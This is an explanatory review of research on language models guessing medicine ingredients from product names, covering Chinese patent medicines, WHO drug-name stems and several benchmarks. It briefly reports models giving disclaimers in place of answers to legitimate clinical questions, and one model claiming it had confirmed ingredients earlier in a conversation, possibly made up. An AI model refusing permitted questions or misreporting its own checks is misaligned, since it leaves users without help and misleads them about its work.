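# Over-Reliance on Names by Large Language Models: How Drug and Product Names Stand In for Contents

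## What a product's name tells, and how reliance on it is tested

New Snow Tablets (Xin Xue Pian), a traditional Chinese medicine, contain no snow or ice water. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses them to illustrate a failing of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When asked what a Chinese medicine contains, the models often relied on the words in its name.

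Language models learn which words tend to go together from large amounts of text. A product's name usually matches its contents, so it is a good predictor of them for both models and shoppers, though peanut butter contains peanuts and no butter. The contents of a product are its ingredients, and the contents of a text or computer program are its words or code. The answer to a question about contents depends only on the contents. If the maker of New Snow Tablets renamed them, the ingredients would stay the same, and so should the answer to a question about what the tablets contain.

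### How much a name gives away

The most informative names belong to ordinary prescription drugs. Such a drug usually has a generic name, which is the official name of its active ingredient, and one or more brand names used by the companies that sell it. The World Health Organization (WHO) has run a programme for choosing generic names since 1953, and it gives the names of related substances a shared part. WHO's *The use of stems in the selection of International Nonproprietary Names (INN)* (2013) lists these parts with their meanings, such as *-caine* for local anaesthetics, *-astine* for antihistamines and *-azepam* for relatives of the tranquilliser diazepam. WHO calls them stems, but Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, a study of made-up drug names, call them affixes and use "stem" for the rest of the word. The plain term "ending" avoids this confusion and fits most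 of them, though a few come at the front of the name, such as *calci* for vitamin D and its relatives.

Related drugs share name endings so that a doctor or pharmacist can recognise from an unfamiliar name that the substance belongs to a group with similar activity, according to WHO's *Health products policy and standards*. The ending signals only the class of substance, and WHO avoids names that suggest a body part, a disease or a treatment. Small differences in spelling can change the meaning. The ending *-ast* marks drugs for asthma and allergy that do not work mainly as antihistamines, while *-astine* marks antihistamines. At the end of a word, *-caine* marks a local anaesthetic, but *-cain-* inside a word marks a type of heart-rhythm drug.

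WHO also lists exceptions. Calcitonin begins with *calci* but is a polypeptide (a chain of amino acids) unrelated to vitamin D. Dihydrotachysterol belongs to the vitamin D group but doesn't have *calci* in its name. WHO revises the definitions of older endings as new information comes in, and it updates the list, most recently with its *INN Stem Book Addendum 202602-2024* (2026).

Brand names should carry none of these signals. In 1993 the World Health Assembly, which governs WHO, asked member states to discourage trade marks built from generic names or their endings, saying they confuse people and could harm patients. WHO does not choose names for herbal substances or, by policy, for mixtures, so most traditional medicines fall outside the system.

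Chinese patent medicines are ready-made preparations. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Commercial Chinese polyherbal preparation*, counted 9,986 of them in the national drug database, with between one and ninety ingredients each. A name of a few characters cannot list ninety ingredients, so makers choose names in different ways. Some name the product after one ingredient. Saiga Horn Capsules, for example, contain the horn of the saiga antelope and nine other ingredients, including honeysuckle, mint oil and liquorice. Other products are named after an effect, such as Huoxue Tongmai, roughly "enliven the blood and open the vessels", or after an image, such as New Snow.

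Food supplement names often advertise an effect instead of stating the contents. Ricke and Seifert (2024), in *Disinformation on dietary supplements by German influencers on Instagram*, examined 105 supplements and judged that 59 of the names (56%) promised a false or exaggerated effect. These included "Zell Boost" and "Flora Zauber" ("flora magic"), but not "Vitamin B12". The share was 25% for products with a single ingredient and 65% for mixtures. Ricke and Seifert rated the names themselves, but the difference makes sense, because a single ingredient can serve as the product's name, while a list of eight, the average in the sample, would be too long.

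### The same name, different contents

Even an informative name does not determine a product's contents. Zhang and colleagues describe two products, Dachuanxiong Oral Liquid and Tianshu Capsule, with the same two main ingredients, chuanxiong (a relative of lovage) and gastrodia (an orchid). The first name includes the word chuanxiong, but the second spells out neither plant. Products with similar names can also have different ingredients. Huoxue Tongmai Tablets have seventeen main ingredients, from peach kernel to ginseng, and doctors use them for angina. Huoxue Tongmai Capsules contain only leech, and their uses include treating injuries and absent periods.

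The names of single plants are no more reliable. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *ShennongAlpha*, a paper on an online database of natural medicines, give the example of the malaria drug artemisinin. Old Chinese texts recommended a plant called Qing Hao against malaria, but the name could mean at least six species of *Artemisia*. Researchers found artemisinin in just one of them, *Artemisia annua*, whose Chinese name is Huang Hua Hao, and not in the species that botanists now call Qing Hao. The 2020 edition of the *Chinese Pharmacopoeia*, the official book of standards for medicines, resolves the ambiguity by naming *Artemisia annua* as the only plant to use. Yang and colleagues count more than three-quarters of the natural materials in that edition as still having ambiguous names.

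English names can be ambiguous too. *A review of issues of nomenclature and taxonomy of Hypericum perforatum L* (Dauncey, Irving and Allkin, 2017) points out that "St John's wort" in everyday use can mean any of about 500 species of *Hypericum*, each with its own chemistry. It makes much the same point about whole formulas. Makers of Long Dan Xie Gan Wan, a traditional pill, may substitute one plant for another, and nobody can tell from the name which plant is in the box.

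### Filling a gap, or overriding the contents

A shortcut is a cue that often gives the right answer without being what makes the answer right. The ending *-cillin* is a shortcut to "antibiotic". It works for ampicillin, but ampicillin kills bacteria because of its molecule and would do so under any name. An answer is name-driven if it changes with the name, or if one can read it off the name, whatever the contents are. One form of this is the literal reading, which takes the words in a product's name as a list of its ingredients: saiga horn and nothing else for Saiga Horn Capsules, say, or gallbladder for Bear Bile Capsules, which contain an extract of bile. (The Chinese word covers both.)

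Many wrong answers about a product's contents have nothing to do with its name. Yang and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave *Ephedra sinica* as the only source of the herb Ma Huang, although the pharmacopoeia allows three species of *Ephedra*. The name "Ma Huang" doesn't suggest *sinica* over the other two. Wikipedia's entry contained the same mistake, and a model can learn such an error from its training text.

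A name-driven answer can arise in two ways. Gap-filling is when the model guesses from the name because it has not learned the contents and nobody has supplied them. Override is when the model answers from the name even though it has learned the contents or the prompt (the text the user gives the model) states them.

Suppose a user asks for the ingredients of New Snow Tablets, and a model that has never come across the recipe answers that they contain snow. The answer is wrong, but the name was the only evidence the model had. A pharmacist would make a similar inference about an unfamiliar drug whose name ends in *-cillin*, and WHO designed such endings with that in mind. Still, the model should have said that it was guessing. Now suppose the user pastes in the full ingredient list, which does not include snow, and the model still answers snow. Only this second case shows that a name can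 override better evidence about the contents. It is also more worrying in practice, because the obvious way to prevent such guesses is to give the model the facts, and here it already has them.

Both cases fit what Mo and colleagues call a "morphological shortcut", a prediction based on a word's form instead of specific knowledge of the drug.

Override is harder to prove when the prompt doesn't state the product's contents. The tester then has to show that the model has learned them, usually by asking about them in another way. But a model that gives a recipe in response to one wording may fail to give it in response to another for reasons unrelated to the name. Stating the contents in the prompt removes most of that doubt.

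### Three test designs

Researchers can test reliance on a product's name by changing the name while keeping the contents the same. For example, a tester could ask for the ingredients of Dachuanxiong Capsules and then, in the same words, for those of Tianshu Capsules. If the model lists chuanxiong for the first but not the second, its answer depends on the name, since nothing else in the question has changed. This does not show that the model has a particular weakness for names, because it may never have learned what Tianshu is, or it may answer worse for whichever name is rarer in its training text. To test whether the name overrides information about the contents, the tester has to add the ingredient list to both questions. If the answers still differ, ignorance of the recipe cannot explain it. Matching answers do not rule out reliance on names, because two names can prompt the same guess.

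The opposite design keeps the name and changes the contents. Li and colleagues gave models the name of a medicine with either its true ingredient list or a list with half the ingredients replaced, and asked whether the name and list matched. A model that has learned the recipe and uses the list should accept the true list and reject the altered one. If it accepts both, its answers did not depend on the contents, but that is not yet a reason to think they depended on the name, because a model that answers yes to every question would give the same result.

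A more precise version of the test gives the ingredients in the prompt. One could tell a model that Huoxue Tongmai Capsules contain only leech and ask whether they contain any plant, then tell it that they contain peach kernel and safflower and ask again. The model needs no knowledge of the real product, so if it answers yes both times, it has disregarded the list. A control with a neutral name such as "Product A" would still help, since a model may misread a list under any name.

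Testers can also pick items whose names mislead. With most products, a right answer doesn't show whether the model learned the contents from a source such as a pharmacopoeia or inferred them from the name. Compound Danshen Tablets, for example, do contain danshen, a kind of sage. But if a model answers "snow" for New Snow Tablets, it very likely took that from the name. Calcitonin could be used the same way among generic drugs, since a model that calls it a relative of vitamin D has probably gone by the spelling. Such errors don't reveal whether the model knew better, so it may simply have been filling a gap in its knowledge. The error rate on names chosen to mislead also doesn't show how often models go wrong on ordinary products.

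Testers can go further and rule out knowledge of the drug by making up names that refer to nothing. Mo and colleagues join a meaningless beginning to a real ending to get "dimicillin", and the same beginning to a meaningless ending of the same length to get "dimiglimto". The correct response to either name is that no such drug exists. If a model describes dimicillin as an antibiotic but rejects dimiglimto, the ending alone must be responsible. This result cannot be evidence of override, since dimicillin has no contents to override. It also leaves open whether the same model relies on the ending when asked about ampicillin, a real drug that its training may have covered well.

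### An early precedent

The worry is older than today's chatbots. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, fills in missing words. In 2019 it did surprisingly well on LAMA, a set of factual questions typically worded like "The native language of Jean Marais is ___". Fabio Petroni and colleagues, who built LAMA, took the scores as a sign that BERT had memorised facts and suggested that models like it might become an alternative to databases, but Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) disagreed in *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*.

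They compare BERT to a friend at a quiz. Asked for the native language of Jean Marais, a French actor, the friend says French. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor whose surname sounds Italian, the friend says Italian. The friend scores 50% without knowing anything about either man. BERT gave the same two answers. It also answered Albanian for Orane Demazis and Kurdish for Kad Merad, both French actors.

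Poerner and colleagues removed the questions that could be answered from a name, to see how far such guesses had raised BERT's score. One filter deleted every question whose answer appears inside the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. It removed 81% of the questions about manufacturers. Another filter dealt with people's names, in questions about birthplace, place of death, nationality and language. For each part of a name, the researchers asked BERT which language, city or country it was common in, depending on the question, and deleted the question if the correct answer was among BERT's top three guesses. On the remaining questions, BERT's accuracy (the share of first answers that were right, averaged over the types of question) fell by 5% to 10%.

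The drop shows that BERT's original score mixed recalling facts with guessing them. It does not measure how many answers BERT had guessed, because the filters remove facts that are easy to guess, including some that BERT may well have memorised.

Poerner and colleagues also built a variant, E-BERT, that replaces the spelling of a name with a single code for the person or thing, learned from Wikipedia. E-BERT answered French for all four actors, and its score fell less than BERT's when the questions were filtered. Where it did worse than BERT on the unfiltered questions, the name usually contained the answer, as with the Apple Watch. Some of E-BERT's advantage must come from extra knowledge, since the codes carry information from Wikipedia's links, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the name. Versions that combined the name with the code beat both BERT and E-BERT on the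 original questions, which fits Poerner and colleagues' view that guessing from names is a useful ability but shouldn't be counted as knowledge of facts.

BERT seems to have been filling in missing information when it answered the questions about the actors. None of the questions stated the actor's language, and before BERT answered "Italian" for Ceccaldi, nobody had shown that it had learned he was a French speaker.

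## Asking models what Chinese medicines contain

In a study published in April 2025, Li and colleagues asked language models to list all the ingredients of 220 medicines drawn at random from the *Chinese Pharmacopoeia*, which gives the official recipe for each. The question, asked in Chinese, translates as "What are the ingredients of the drug", followed by the medicine's name. The models were told to leave out doses and production steps, and they had no options to choose from.

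Earlier tests of Chinese-medicine knowledge had mostly used multiple-choice exams. Li and colleagues suspected that such exams hide gaps in a model's knowledge, since a model may recognise a recipe that it could not write down. An open question gives the model no options to recognise, but it also pushes the model to write something. The standard wording did not offer "I don't know" as an answer, and in at least one sample conversation the prompt described the model as a senior expert in Chinese medicine.

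The eight models were small or old even then. OpenAI had released GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. The other seven have 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), when the largest models of the time had hundreds of billions. Two of the seven are general chatbots, LLaMA3-Chinese-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-7B, a much smaller model related to the well-known DeepSeek-R1. The other five, HuatuoGPT2-7B and four versions of BianCang, specialise in Chinese medicine. BianCang's developers made it by further training Alibaba's Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models on medical texts and patient records. Because half of the eight models are versions of BianCang, the sample is less varied than it looks.

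Every model got most of the 220 medicines wrong. Li and colleagues describe three patterns in the errors: literal readings of the name, overuse of common herbs, and what they call erratic behaviour, which is mostly repetition. They give no score for this test, such as a count of perfect lists or an average share of correct ingredients, so readers can't tell which model did best or how far off a typical answer was.

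### Eight sample answers

The study's appendix contains eight answers to the open question, covering six medicines. Li and colleagues chose them to illustrate the errors, so they cannot show how common each error was.

| Medicine, and what its name means | Model | Answer | Contents, according to Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saiga Horn Capsules | BianCang-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Saiga horn | Saiga horn and nine other ingredients |
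| Sanqi Shangyao Capsules ("sanqi injury medicine") | BianCang-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17 ingredients, including sanqi | Eight ingredients, including sanqi |
| Sanqi Shangyao Capsules | LLaMA3-Chinese-8B-Instruct | Astragalus, rehmannia | As above |
| Jiannao Anshen Tablets ("strengthen the brain, calm the mind") | BianCang-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20 ingredients, most of them three times | – |
| Jiannao Anshen Tablets | LLaMA3-Chinese-8B-Instruct | Deer antler, saiga horn, astragalus | – |
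| Si Wu Granules ("four things") | LLaMA3-Chinese-8B-Instruct | Danshen, red peony, codonopsis, bupleurum | – |
| Xinnaojian Tablets ("heart and brain health") | HuatuoGPT2-7B | Ten ingredients, none of them tea | Tea leaves |
| Tongjingbao Granules ("period pain treasure") | GPT-3.5-Turbo | A list that repeats chuanxiong | – |

Only the answer about Saiga Horn Capsules, in which BianCang lists just the horn, is a plain literal reading of the name. That answer is wrong if Li and colleagues' list of ten ingredients is right, but the list looks like the recipe for Lingyang Ganmao, a cold remedy with a similar name. If the capsules contain only horn, the model's answer is correct.

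Li and colleagues report the same pattern with Compound Danshen Tablets. GPT-3.5-Turbo would list only danshen, the herb in the name, while BianCang and most of the general models would list danshen and then add common herbs. Danshen is a correct ingredient, so the mistake lies in what the models leave out or add. This is a milder error than answering "snow" for New Snow Tablets. None of the eight sample answers takes a false ingredient from the name in that way, and none covers New Snow Tablets.

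An answer from a year earlier comes closer. In *CPMI-ChatGLM*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) described a small Chinese model they had trained on the package inserts of patent medicines. When told about a man with toothache and mouth ulcers, one version of the model recommended San Huang Tang, "three yellows decoction", and listed five ingredients: Da Huang, Huang Qu, Huang Qin, Huang Bai and Cang Zhu. Four of the five have *huang*, "yellow", in their names. The model seems to have picked herbs that matched the word, and Liu and colleagues found that it invented the manufacturer in the same answer. But they don't give the true recipe, and a medicine called "three yellows" may well contain several herbs with *huang* in their names, so a model that partly knew the recipe might produce the same pattern.

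### Names that state a purpose

Most of the names in the table don't mention an ingredient. Xinnaojian Tablets are named for heart and brain health, and according to Li and colleagues they contain only tea leaves. HuatuoGPT2-7B listed astragalus, kudzu root, danshen, cinnamon twig, sanqi, epimedium, chuanxiong, fo-ti, pearl and borneol, and it denied that the tablets contained tea when the researchers suggested it. A literal reading of the name cannot explain this list, because the name mentions no herb. But danshen, sanqi and chuanxiong are all common in Chinese medicines for the circulation, so the model may have inferred from the name what the tablets are for and then listed herbs that usually go into such products.

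BianCang's answer for Jiannao Anshen Tablets fits the same explanation. The name refers to calming the mind, and the model's list includes sour jujube seed, a herb for poor sleep. Such an answer follows from the name without taking it literally. Li and colleagues have no category for it and describe the list as a pile of common herbs. A newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, makes the same association in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), which compares models and doctors on real cases. It added insomnia to the complaints of a patient with a cough, and sour jujube seed to the prescription.

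That list also shows the third pattern, repetition. After twenty different ingredients, BianCang goes back to the third, chuanxiong, and lists the same eighteen again. It then repeats them once more and breaks off mid-word. Small language models sometimes get stuck in loops like this on any subject, so the loop shows that the model had no recipe to finish, but not whether it relied on the name. GPT-3.5-Turbo also repeated chuanxiong for Tongjingbao Granules, and chuanxiong isn't in that name either.

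Si Wu Granules are harder to judge. The name means "four things", and LLaMA3-Chinese-8B-Instruct listed four herbs. The model may have taken the number from the name, or the match may be a coincidence, since its other two lists have two and three items and any short list has a fair chance of having four.

Two models answered the question about what Sanqi Shangyao Capsules contain. The first word of the product's name, sanqi, refers to an ingredient related to ginseng. LLaMA3-Chinese-8B-Instruct left it out and listed astragalus and rehmannia, neither of which is in the capsules. A model that relied mainly on names would have included sanqi, so this answer did not come from reading the name literally.

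BianCang did much better. It listed seventeen ingredients, including five of the true eight: sanqi, safflower, red peony, borneol and aconite (a poisonous root), if we ignore a difference in how the aconite is prepared. The other twelve don't belong. Of the five correct ingredients, only sanqi appears in the name. The model could have memorized part of the recipe, or it could have listed common ingredients of injury medicines because the name includes "injury medicine". The twelve wrong ingredients fit the second explanation, since they include frankincense, myrrh and dragon's blood (a red resin), all traditional remedies for injuries, but both explanations may be true.

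### The liquorice count

For the open question, Li and colleagues give figures only for how often herbs appear. They compared the number of medicines that contain each herb with the number of answers from BianCang-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that list it. Liquorice, the most common ingredient in the sample, is in 55 of the 220 medicines, but the model listed it in 153 of its 220 answers. The model also listed every other herb found in more than a tenth of the medicines too often, and it never listed many of the rare ones.

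Precision for liquorice is the share of the 153 answers listing it that were correct. Recall is the share of the 55 medicines containing it for which the model listed it. Even with perfect recall, at least 98 answers would list liquorice for a medicine that has none, so precision can be at most 55/153, or about 36%.

BianCang had some information about which medicines contain which herbs, although far too little to write a correct list. Li and colleagues report precision between 35% and 50% for the ten most common ingredients. If liquorice falls in that range, the model must have listed it correctly about 54 times, which is nearly every time it belonged. The other 99 or so mentions were for the 165 medicines without liquorice, a rate of 60%. If the model had guessed blindly at the same overall rate, it would have listed liquorice for about 70% of medicines whether or not they contain it,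 and its precision would have been 25%, the share of medicines that do. None of the other common herbs is in more than 55 medicines, so blind guessing could not have given a precision above 25% for them either.

It is unclear why BianCang's figure is 70%. *Polygalae Radix shortens the circadian period through activation of the CaMKII pathway*, a laboratory study of plant drugs and the body clock, lists the ingredients of 138 preparations in Kampo, the Japanese branch of Chinese medicine. Liquorice is in 67.4% of them. Perhaps BianCang learned how often liquorice occurs from books of traditional prescriptions and applied that rate to factory-made medicines, in which it is much rarer. The match could also be a coincidence, since the Kampo preparations are different medicines from another country.

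Li and colleagues found the same overuse of common herbs in all eight models, to different degrees. The specialised models were slightly better at telling medicines apart. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* describes a related pattern in answers about patients, where specialised models often reuse the same template from one case to the next, although treating a patient is a different task from recalling a recipe.

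### Do the answers come mainly from names?

Li and colleagues conclude that current models "rely primarily on drug names" and lack systematic knowledge of the medicines. Their results clearly show the lack of knowledge, but they don't establish the word "primarily", because the paper doesn't report how many of the 220 answers were literal readings or how many of the 220 names contain the word for an ingredient. A count of literal readings would mean little without the second number, because a model can hardly read ingredients off a name like Xinnaojian.

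The liquorice count is evidence against the claim that the model takes a medicine's ingredients from its name. Few Chinese medicines have liquorice in their names, so a model that did this would rarely mention it, but BianCang mentioned it in seven answers out of ten. How often a herb appears in BianCang's training text explains much of what the model wrote better than the product's name does.

Only the medicine's name changed from one question to the next, so the name must be what made BianCang's lists better than blind guesses. The model may have used the name to recall part of a recipe it had learned, as a person would, which is not a fault. Or it may have inferred a use from the words in the name and then listed herbs that suit that use. In that case, reliance on names would be broader than the literal readings that Li and colleagues describe, and closer to what they claim.

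The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, but asking the model for the ingredients of an invented medicine could. The medicine would have a name in the style of Xinnaojian, meaning something like "heart and brain comfort". If the model gave much the same ten herbs as before, the meaning of the name would be enough to produce the list. Li and colleagues could also sort the 220 real names into those that mention a true ingredient, those that mention a false one (like New Snow) and those that mention none, and compare the errors in the answers they already have.

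The data support a narrower conclusion. Seven small models and one older one could not reproduce the official recipes of most medicines in the sample. Their answers seldom, if ever, acknowledged this and instead listed plausible ingredients. These were sometimes the ingredient in the medicine's name, probably sometimes herbs that suited the purpose in the name, and very often herbs that are widely used. All of this fits gap-filling, and the open-ended question could not have shown override.

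### Tests since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, with either the same models or newer ones. The result is also old, so it is weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026. Several research groups have since tested models on Chinese medicine, but with other kinds of questions.

The specialised models look far more knowledgeable in exams. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 38,279 five-option multiple-choice questions from Chinese licensing exams. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a general model from the family that two of the BianCang versions come from, answered 75% correctly. On a subset that licensed practitioners also took, about a third of which deals with herbs and formulas, it scored 87%, against 65% for the majority vote of three practitioners. On questions in the full set with more than one correct option, where it had to select exactly the right ones, its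 score fell to 50%. Those questions are the closest in form to an ingredient list, though the model still only had to recognise the answers.

Huang and colleagues also found that the language of the training text mattered more than the size of the model. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got 61% of the questions right, while Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion, got 40%. They think the most likely reason is that Qwen's developers used much more Chinese text. This suggests that missing knowledge is the main cause of bad answers about Chinese medicines, at least for models trained mostly on English. It doesn't explain BianCang's bad answers, because that model was trained on plenty of Chinese text.

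Exam scores may overstate what the models know. In *LingLanMedBench*, Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models on old exam questions and on 5,948 new questions about Chinese patent medicines, based on the pharmacopoeia and package inserts. They suspect that the old exam questions, or close paraphrases, were in the models' training text, while the patent-medicine questions had never been on the public internet. A BianCang model with 7 billion parameters, built on Qwen2.5 like two of the models in Li and colleagues' study, scored 88.9% on the exam questions, slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5, but it scored well below GPT-5 on single-choice questions about patent medicines.

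| Model | Licensing exam | Patent medicines, one correct option | Patent medicines, several correct options |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.0% | 74.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 | 87.6% | 67.3% | 35.4% |
| BianCang-7B | 88.9% | 58.4% | 24.7% |

These are the best available figures for what larger models know about the products that Li and colleagues asked about. DeepSeek-R1 here is the full model, not the small one with the same name. It and GPT-5 both did better than BianCang but still missed at least a quarter of the single-choice questions. Hua and colleagues do not score questions about ingredients separately, and they mention uses, warnings and ways of taking the medicine when describing the question set, so ingredients may be only a small part of it.

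They also gave models real patients' notes and asked for a prescription. When GPT-5 had to choose the doctor's prescription from five options, it was right 90.6% of the time. When it had to write one itself, only 28% of the herbs it listed were in the doctor's version, and it included 39% of the herbs the doctor had used. This is partly because several prescriptions can be reasonable for one patient, whereas a patent medicine has one official recipe. Still, a good score at choosing between lists of herbs is no evidence that a model can write one.

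Zhao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines*, put 80 questions about specific prescriptions to eight more recent models and had five specialists mark the free-text answers from 1 to 5 against official guidelines. In Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 4.62 and GPT-4o 4.25, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 2.90 in its "thinking" mode. The weaker models often lost marks for giving disclaimers instead of answers. If newer models treat ingredient questions the same way, advice to ask a pharmacist might replace some of the invented lists that Li and colleagues saw. But Zhao and colleagues asked about treatment, and they left out guidelines on patent medicines.

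Other recent tests either leave out ingredients or count them only as part of a broader score. *Should I Believe in What Medical AI Says?* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models on six tasks about medication in Chinese, from dosage to interactions, but none of the tasks covered what a drug contains. *TCM-5CEval* (2025) added questions on the science of herbal drugs to an earlier test, and Kimi K2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the top scorers. *TianHui* (2025) comes closest to repeating Li and colleagues' test. Its developers had models write 566 package inserts for patent medicines. Such inserts normally list the ingredients, but the developers scored each text as a whole by its similarity to the real insert, so a model can do well by getting the standard warnings right. Counting the correct ingredients in those texts would come close to asking Li and colleagues'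 question again.

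## Asking models to check an ingredient list

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave the same eight models a medicine's name and a list of ingredients, and asked whether the medicine consisted of those ingredients. The models had to answer with only "Yes" or "No", so this test, unlike the open question, produced scores.

The researchers randomly chose 110 of the 220 medicines and left their ingredient lists as the pharmacopoeia gives them. In each of the other 110 lists, they replaced a random half of the ingredients with wrong ones. They replaced half because a list with no correct ingredients would be too easy to reject, while a list with only one or two wrong ones might match some other pharmacopoeia. They don't explain how they halved a recipe with an odd number of ingredients, or with only one, such as Xinnaojian Tablets, whose only ingredient is tea leaves.

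### The counts behind the percentages

Li and colleagues report accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall in one number. Precision is the share of accepted lists that were true, and recall is the share of true lists that the model accepted. Readers can use these figures to work out how many lists each model accepted.

GPT-3.5-Turbo had a recall of 79.09%, so it accepted 87 of the 110 true lists. Those 87 made up 53.37% of all the lists it accepted (its precision), so it accepted 87 / 0.5337 = 163 lists in total. The other 76 accepted lists were false, which means it rejected the remaining 34 false lists. It therefore gave 87 + 34 = 121 right answers out of 220, or 55%, which matches the reported accuracy. The same steps give whole numbers for every other model.

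| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | True lists accepted (of 110) | False lists accepted (of 110) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55% | 53.37% | 79.09% | 63.74% | 87 | 76 |
| LLaMA3-Chinese-8B-Instruct | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.67% | 110 | 110 |
| BianCang-Qwen2-7B | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.67% | 110 | 110 |
| BianCang-Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.67% | 110 | 110 |
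| BianCang-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.67% | 110 | 110 |
| BianCang-Qwen2.5-7B | 50.91% | 50.46% | 100% | 67.07% | 110 | 108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 70.91% | 100% | 41.82% | 58.97% | 46 | 0 |
| HuatuoGPT2-7B | 56.36% | 81.82% | 16.36% | 27.27% | 18 | 4 |

Four models answered yes to all 220 questions, and a fifth model answered no only twice. Because half the lists were true, always answering yes gives 50% accuracy, as does always answering no or, on average, guessing at random. To distinguish these patterns, Li and colleagues also scored the true and false lists separately.

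F1 is misleading here because it ranks the models that always said yes, which made 110 mistakes, above DeepSeek-R1-7B, which made 64. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, explain that this happens because F1 leaves correct rejections out of the calculation. DeepSeek-R1-7B correctly rejected all 110 false lists. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true items accepted and the share of false items rejected. With equal numbers of true and false lists, as here, it is the same as ordinary accuracy, so it ranks DeepSeek-R1-7B first. They derive it from Youden's J, the share of true items accepted minus the share of false items accepted, which is 0 for a model that always says yes, 0.10 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.42 for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

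### Telling lists apart, and leaning towards an answer

GPT-3.5-Turbo accepted 163 lists and HuatuoGPT2-7B only 22, yet their accuracy is almost the same. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pair in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, when they tested whether models know when to use a software tool. The two models scored 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while the other used it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

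They separate the two things with signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence it needs before it says yes. With H for the share of true lists accepted and FA for the share of false lists accepted, the formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

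where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo has H = 0.79 and FA = 0.69, which gives a d′ of about 0.3 and a c of −0.65. HuatuoGPT2-7B has H = 0.16 and FA = 0.04, which gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of 1.4. On this measure HuatuoGPT2-7B was better at telling true lists from false ones, but it was so reluctant to say yes that its accuracy hardly shows it. GPT-3.5-Turbo's small advantage over guessing may even be luck, since chance alone would produce a gap as large as 87 against 76 roughly one time in ten.

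The formulas give no value for a model that says yes to everything. Li and colleagues treat such answers as a sign that the model lacks knowledge of the medicines, but the answers don't measure its knowledge. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether simple statements, some of them negated, were true. He also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several models made no use of that information when answering.

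The BianCang models might be in the same position. One could check by comparing the probability each model assigns to "Yes" for true and false lists. If the probability is higher for true lists, the model has some knowledge of the recipes, even though it always answers yes.

Language models do not always lean towards yes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then as yes/no questions. In English, all five picked the second label 31% to 203% more often when it was worded as "no". Four of the five also said "no" more often when Braun asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant the opposite. He found no consistent pattern in German or Polish. Li and colleagues asked in Chinese, with one wording, so the phrasing may have affected their results. Dong and colleagues checked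 for this by reversing the question. The equivalent here would be "Is this list wrong for Saiga Horn Capsules?" A model biased towards the word "yes" would still say yes to every list, while one biased towards accepting lists would switch to no.

Newer models may still lean slightly towards accepting. When Hua and colleagues gave GPT-5 questions about patent medicines with several right options, 82% of the options it picked were right, and it picked 88% of the right options. So it was a little more likely to add a wrong option than to leave out a right one, as were six of the other seven models in their main comparison. However, these questions cover much more than ingredients.

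### The model that accepted no false list

DeepSeek-R1-7B's result is the most surprising. It accepted 46 ingredient lists, and all of them were true. Li and colleagues say the model's only weakness is a lack of knowledge, but a model with no knowledge of the recipes would have accepted about 23 true lists and 23 false ones.

Li and colleagues print only one piece of the model's reasoning, and it makes this harder to explain. The model was asked whether Huganning Capsules, a liver medicine, consist of stonecrop, danshen, fritillary bulb and ophiopogon root. It answered no, writing that the capsules contain danshen, angelica and white peony and that the other three herbs on the list don't belong. Li and colleagues don't say whether the list came from the true or the false half of the test, but the model had the recipe wrong either way. If the list was true, the answer is wrong, and if it was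 false, two of its four herbs should be genuine, but the model recognised only one.

The model also wrote that it had confirmed the ingredients earlier in the conversation. It may have made that up, or the researchers may have asked many questions in one chat, in which case earlier answers could have influenced later ones.

A model may be able to spot false lists without knowing the recipes. Herbs in a real formula usually go together, so a list with half its herbs swapped at random may look odd under any name. Repeating the test with "Product A" in place of every name would show how much of DeepSeek-R1-7B's success came from the lists alone.

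HuatuoGPT2-7B had a different problem with some medicines, giving the correct ingredients in answer to the open question but then answering "no" when asked whether the same ingredients matched the name. The name was the same both times, so it can't explain the change, which probably came from the yes/no format.

### Adding the pharmacopoeia to the prompt

Li and colleagues then tried retrieval with LLaMA3-Chinese-8B-Instruct, one of the models that had answered yes to every question. Before the model answered each question, their system searched the *Chinese Pharmacopoeia* for the ten most relevant entries and put them at the start of the prompt.

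The prompt also included new instructions to answer "No" if the list was incorrect or did not match the name according to the entries. Three new warnings corresponded to the three error patterns from the open question: some names contain words that look like ingredients but aren't ("Do not interpret them literally"), the model should not assume that common herbs were present, and it should not repeat ingredients.

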